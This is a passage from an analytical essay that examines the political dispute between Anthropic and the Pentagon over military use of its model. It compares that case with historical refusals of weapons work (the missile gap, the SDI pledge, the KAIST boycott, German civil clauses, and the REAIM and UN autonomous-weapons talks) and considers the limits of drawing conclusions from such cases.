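| The supplier or its model may be unreliable | Michael, D.C. Circuit majority | No |
| Courts should be cautious during a war | D.C. Circuit in April | No, but it depends on an actual conflict |
| Anthropic is "woke" or ideological | Trump, Hegseth | No |
| American companies must compete with foreign ones | Supporters of Anthropic | Yes |

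The arguments in the last row use the race frame to defend a company that had refused, the reverse of its usual use, which suggests that the frame does not always make refusal harder. The Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said the Pentagon's actions created uncertainty while American companies were "competing with global counterparts to lead in AI". According to the law firm BCLP, a brief it wrote for a taxpayers' group argued that the measures would deny Anthropic the scale it needs to compete globally.

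The infrastructure frame explains much more. The Pentagon's central worry was that it depended on a model whose maker might object to how it was used. The worry had a real basis, because Claude was part of military systems during a war, but it also let officials describe an ordinary commercial refusal as a threat to operations. In the terms of securitization theory, Hegseth presented a supplier's contract terms as a danger to soldiers' lives and used an exceptional power against the supplier. The D.C. Circuit accepted part of that claim, but Lin did not.

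Personal and partisan conflict explain actions that the infrastructure frame can't, since a risk to military software is no reason to stop a housing agency from using Claude or to call Anthropic "radical left". Hegseth also attacked the company for its links with "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei told employees that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. The leak came too late to have influenced the designation, and Amodei was not a neutral observer, but Trump's own words make the partisan element difficult to deny.

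Less hostile Pentagon leaders would probably also have pressed Anthropic to drop its limits, though they might have settled for ending the contract. Michael had begun to question suppliers' terms in August 2025, months before the public quarrel, and Hegseth demanded the same clause from every AI supplier. Lin largely concluded that the security argument was a pretext for the measures before her, but this history suggests that it was more than a pretext in the wider dispute.

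The quarrel could fade if the people involved change, but the rule in Trump's June 2026 memorandum against companies that repeatedly depart from the administration's AI policy may outlast it. Officials could use that rule against a supplier that has never publicly criticized the administration and has no connection to the opposing party.

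## Comparisons with earlier weapons research and other countries

Anthropic lost its defence work under one American administration, during a war. In other periods and countries, scientists and universities have also refused military work while their governments warned of a dangerous rival. Some refused in large numbers, and a few won what they asked for.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II, followed that autumn. According to a CIA (1975) history, American intelligence agencies judged in their next estimate that the Soviet test programme had "an extremely high priority" and might even be a crash effort. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and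 John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built:

| Source | Soviet ICBMs in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA forecast, late 1957 | 100 |
| CIA forecast, early 1960 | 36 by the end of the year |
| Deployed by the end of 1960 | 2 |

The CIA's original forecast was 50 times too high, and the Air Force's was 250 times too high. The United States fielded its first ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union did.

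The agencies knew about the tests but couldn't see whether the Soviet Union was producing missiles in quantity. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, but Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that only a mission in late 1961 proved that no missile fields were hidden in Siberia. Until then the Air Force, which would operate many of the missiles built in response, could keep defending a high estimate. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so American assumptions probably contributed to the error too.

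In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA argued that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. It attributed the crisis to the impression that Soviet successes in rocketry had made on analysts, legislators and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but its explanation is plausible because Sputnik had alarmed Americans before most of them heard any estimate of how many missiles the Soviets had.

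President Eisenhower resisted demands for a much larger missile programme, partly because of secret reconnaissance that he couldn't cite in public. His successor, Kennedy, sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes in early 1961, although his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February that there was no evidence of a large Soviet build-up. By September a new estimate put the Soviet Union's ICBMs at 25 at most, according to the wiki article *Missile gap*. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. A policy adopted during a scare can apparently continue after the evidence for the scare has gone, though Kennedy had other reasons to build missiles, including a crisis over Berlin.

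Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because missiles are large and stay in one place. AI is much harder to inspect. Researchers estimate China's lag in months by comparing the models that American and Chinese companies release, but photographs can't show what an unreleased model or a classified targeting system can do. A mistaken estimate of Chinese military AI could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did, and it could just as easily be too low as too high.

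### The pledge against "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a partly space-based shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". In spring 1985 its science office began recruiting university researchers, received about 3,000 inquiries and publicized them as proof of academic enthusiasm. Physicists who disagreed started collecting signatures at Cornell and the University of Illinois.

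The signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Their statement, which the American Physical Society reproduces, argued that anyone who took the money would lend a university's name to a dubious programme when its managers wanted prestigious institutions involved to win votes in Congress. The scientists hoped that refusing would make SDI less respectable, even if the programme could still find enough researchers.

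The pledge spread quickly. In October 1985, the Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* reported that it had reached more than 40 campuses, and that most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. At Princeton, 75% of the physics faculty and 60% of the mathematics faculty had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported 6,500 signatures by May 1986, including those of 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. British scientists circulated a similar pledge, and Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported that 545 out of 1,051 had signed in the departments it had reached.

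Because a petition counts only the people who agree with it, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Physics Today (1986) reported that they opposed SDI by nearly two to one. A rival group of about 90 scientists supported the programme on moral as well as technical grounds, saying that a defence against nuclear attack made "good common and good moral sense".

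These scientists refused at the height of a rivalry with a state that had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at their country. Their pledge still attracted wide support, which suggests that security framing does not always weaken refusal. One reason for the support is that signing carried little risk for most physicists. They had other sources of money, and a university can't easily dismiss a tenured professor for not applying for a grant. Some signatories would never have applied anyway. People at government and industrial laboratories, whose employers might do the work, could lose their jobs by refusing. Some of them instead wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which expressed "serious concerns" about SDI. They included Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who co-wrote the Unix operating system.

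The signatories could also argue as experts on security. John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois who helped organize the pledge, argued in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the "overriding reason" for it was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely and offer only "imaginary protection". Nearly 7,000 people had signed by then. Dario Amodei made a similar argument 40 years later, saying that unreliable autonomous weapons would endanger American troops. Both men accepted that the country needed defending but disputed that these weapons would defend it.

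Officials were unmoved, and Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, told the journal *Science* in 1986 that professors could criticize the department but he did not have to fund them. Judges in Anthropic's case later disagreed on the similar question of whether the government was choosing its suppliers or punishing a critic.

Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, raised a more sympathetic objection in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. He had deep concerns about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues. When most of a department has signed a pledge, a young researcher who wants the grant may not feel free to take it. Any collective refusal strong enough to affect a programme will probably raise this problem, though individual refusals don't.

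Supporters and opponents of SDI both told the *Los Angeles Times* that the pledge was unlikely to cripple it. Defence contractors and government laboratories did most of the work, so the programme could continue without the professors. Critics hoped instead that Congress would slow the funding. Congress did give SDI less than Reagan requested, though its budget kept growing through the decade. Legislators were also worried about the deficit and the treaty limiting missile defences, and they doubted the shield would work, as physicists had been telling them it wouldn't. The pledge may have helped limit the funding, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the accompanying testimony and technical studies.

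SDI was a plan for weapons that didn't exist and needed years of research. A company that sells a general-purpose language model has already done the research, so its scientists can't withhold it by declining a grant. But only a few companies make the most advanced models, so an army can lose more from one company's refusal than from the refusal of thousands of physicists. The company's refusal also gives the government a single target to punish.

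### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean newspapers reported that the centre would work on projects such as "AI-equipped unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. Researchers abroad were also worried about Hanwha's record because, they said, it had developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry gun.

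In early April 2018, as Google employees were signing their letter against Project Maven, more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST. They would not visit it, host its staff or work with any part of it until its president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". Crowder (2018) quotes their complaint that a KAIST research centre would "accelerate the arms race to develop" such weapons. South Korea's security concern is North Korea, with which it has never signed a peace treaty. The boycotters also used arms-race language, but to justify refusing to work with KAIST.

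KAIST replied within hours that it had no plans for such weapons, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that the organizer, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, accepted the assurance and that the boycott ended on 9 April.

The boycotters got the promise they had asked for in less than a week, but its effect is unclear. The boycott may have stopped a project if KAIST had intended to build autonomous weapons, but otherwise KAIST gave up nothing by promising not to build them. Nobody had the right to inspect the laboratory afterwards, the centre stayed open, and the promise didn't bind Hanwha.

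The demand was also narrow, since KAIST could keep its military research and its partner, whereas the Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in 2026 wanted their company to turn down all classified work. KAIST also depended on the boycotters, because a university's reputation rests on visits and joint research with foreign colleagues. The Pentagon can buy AI without any foreign professor's goodwill, so the boycott is a poor model for refusing an AI contract with a large army, though it might still work on a university laboratory or a company that recruits abroad.

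### Germany's civil clauses

Several dozen German universities have adopted a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, a commitment to do research only for civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986. A civil clause resembles a company's usage policy in that the institution decides for everyone who works there.

Bavaria banned such clauses in a law "to promote the Bundeswehr", Germany's armed forces, which took effect in August 2024. The state government justified the law by Russia's war on Ukraine, not by any race in AI. It made three changes for universities:

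- They should cooperate with the Bundeswehr in general.
- They had to cooperate in a particular case if the Bundeswehr asked and the state's science ministry found this necessary for national security.
- They could no longer restrict research to civilian uses.

A teachers' and academics' union led 200 plaintiffs in a challenge before Bavaria's Constitutional Court. On 3 March 2026, the court struck down compulsory cooperation because only the federal parliament may make laws on national defence, and it found that the rule violated academic freedom for the same reason. It upheld the general instruction to cooperate (*Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026).

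The ban on civil clauses remains in force. The court dismissed that part of the challenge without a full ruling, because only a university or faculty could complain about a loss of self-government and none was among the plaintiffs. A university could still bring a case. In *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), the union, GEW Bayern, called the outcome a major partial success. It helps universities that don't want the ministry to assign them military projects, but those that want a rule against military research still can't adopt one.

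The judges thought the ban gave individual scientists more freedom, because a university could no longer stop an inventor from offering results to the army. They added that the ban doesn't entitle the army to take anyone's research. Their argument is a legal version of Ruina's argument against the SDI boycott, and it has some force, since a civil clause binds people who disagree with it. But a researcher who declines military work has little effect if a colleague accepts it, so removing the common rule makes refusal less effective even if everyone keeps the right to refuse.

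The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause works similarly. It overrides the supplier's rule and leaves the supplier's employees free to resign. But Germany's constitution protects a professor's choice of research, while an engineer at Google has only an employment contract. Bavaria also had to pass a law, which 200 people could challenge in court, whereas the Pentagon needed only new contract language.

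### Military-AI summits

States can also limit their own use of military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which ended in a declaration without legal force. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, traces the falling support:

| Summit | Declaration | States endorsing | United States | China |
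|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 within three weeks | No | No |

Thirty-five of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. They agreed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only where this was "consistent with national security".

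People at the summit gave rivalry as one reason so few countries signed. Ruben Brekelmans, defence minister of the Netherlands, which did sign, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, also quotes him as saying that fast progress in Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to use it responsibly.

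Other reasons had little to do with an AI race. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. A United Nations researcher who advised on the process said that some governments were uncomfortable because the text was more concrete than earlier ones. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* also noted beforehand that the United States would not be driving the discussions, as it had at earlier summits.

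The signatories included countries under severe threat. Ukraine signed during a war with Russia, and South Korea signed with a nuclear-armed neighbour to the north. Signing required little of them, because the principles don't prohibit any weapon. The declaration also omits a recommendation from the summits' own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. These endorsements are weak evidence that threatened states will restrain themselves, but they show that such states don't reject every discussion of limits.

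### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The number of countries voting for United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed since 2023. In November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The full Assembly adopted another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

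The United States wasn't among the opponents in 2023, but it voted no in 2025, alongside Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea. China abstained both times. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* also records that in 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5. Talk of an AI race was already common in Washington in 2023, so it can't by itself explain the shift, and the change of president in January 2025 fits the dates better.

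General Assembly resolutions aren't binding. Countries negotiate actual rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries there agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Campaigners thought this gave negotiators enough to start negotiating a treaty, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that they do so at the convention's review conference in November.

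The United States instead proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes the American paper, in which the United States argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty. The United States also argued that nobody has established that such weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that they can endanger civilians less than weapons without autonomy.

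None of these reasons concerns a rival. The last is an ethical argument for the weapons, and evidence that autonomous systems hit fewer civilians could support it. But it doesn't answer the objection of Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, that letting an algorithm decide who dies is wrong however accurate it becomes. Activists believe that the United States and Russia simply want fewer limits on developing the weapons. That may be true, and a government that feared falling behind would have good reason not to say so, but the paper alone can't establish it.

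Russia was more obstructive. It held up the opening over the European Union's speaking rights, and the conference never formally adopted its agenda. Delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). In 2027 and 2028, countries will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may or may not be legally binding. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear agency, as saying that Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

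The convention's rules explain much of this result. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement, as the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. If each party independently had only a 1% chance of objecting, there would be a 72% chance of at least one objection. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and only about a dozen against. A weak outcome in Geneva is therefore poor evidence of what most governments think.

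Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. Countries did this with cluster munitions, in talks that began in Oslo and led to a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable and oblige companies in member states to refuse the work, but the argument that a rival will build them anyway would remain.

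### The United States and China on human control

Fear of a weapon can also lead rivals to cooperate. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that governments often accept limits only once they see an extreme danger. They cite nuclear arms control and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and they hope that fear of autonomous weapons will have a similar effect. In their view, presenting AI as a race may increase the risks that competing countries want to avoid.

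Biological weapons are a better test of this argument than Kritski and Almeida's short account suggests. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, during the Cold War and before any treaty required it, so a government can refuse a whole class of weapons despite a powerful rival. Nixon was able to do this because the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union later signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. Defenders of the arms-race framing can fairly cite that as a warning about promises that nobody can check.

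In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people rather than AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Xi discussed AI again with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

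The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports him saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" could also mean many things, from approving each attack to choosing in advance the area where a weapon may search for targets. In Geneva that same month, American diplomats were asking for five more years to write voluntary rules.

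The statements nonetheless suggest that leaders can discuss restraint even while framing AI as a race. Trump's administration named its AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump still found it useful to announce guardrails with China. The statements have so far been of little practical use to companies. If both countries bound themselves to human control, a supplier could refuse to build fully autonomous weapons without putting its own side at a disadvantage. But before it could make that argument to the Pentagon, it would need a published text and some way to check that China was complying.

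The history of nuclear diplomacy suggests that such a text may take time to negotiate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China may not yet see themselves as equally vulnerable in AI.

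### Why the cases don't give a rate

Scientists, universities and governments have refused military uses that were framed as security needs, with varied results, so this framing doesn't always weaken refusal. Counting the successes and failures would be misleading, because historians and journalists remember dramatic refusals, while people who quietly dropped their objections may have left no record.

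This can distort the count badly. Suppose that 20 out of 100 refusals succeed, and that 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures leave a good record. A researcher would find 16 successes and 8 failures and conclude that refusal works two times out of three, when the real figure is one in five. If failures were better recorded than successes, perhaps because the press reports punishments, the researcher would underestimate how often refusal works.

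Even if these four refusals had been chosen at random, two successes out of four would mean that the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 93%. The cases also influenced one another, since many of the same researchers campaigned against KAIST's centre and for a treaty in Geneva. Success also meant different things. In Korea it was a public assurance, while for the physicists it was a change in how Congress voted.

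All of these cases also took place under some security threat, so they can't show whether people would have refused more often, or more effectively, without one. To measure that, researchers would need a list of military requests that companies or laboratories received, including those they declined in private, with a record of how officials justified each request. Procurement files could supply part of this list, but the most useful ones are often classified.
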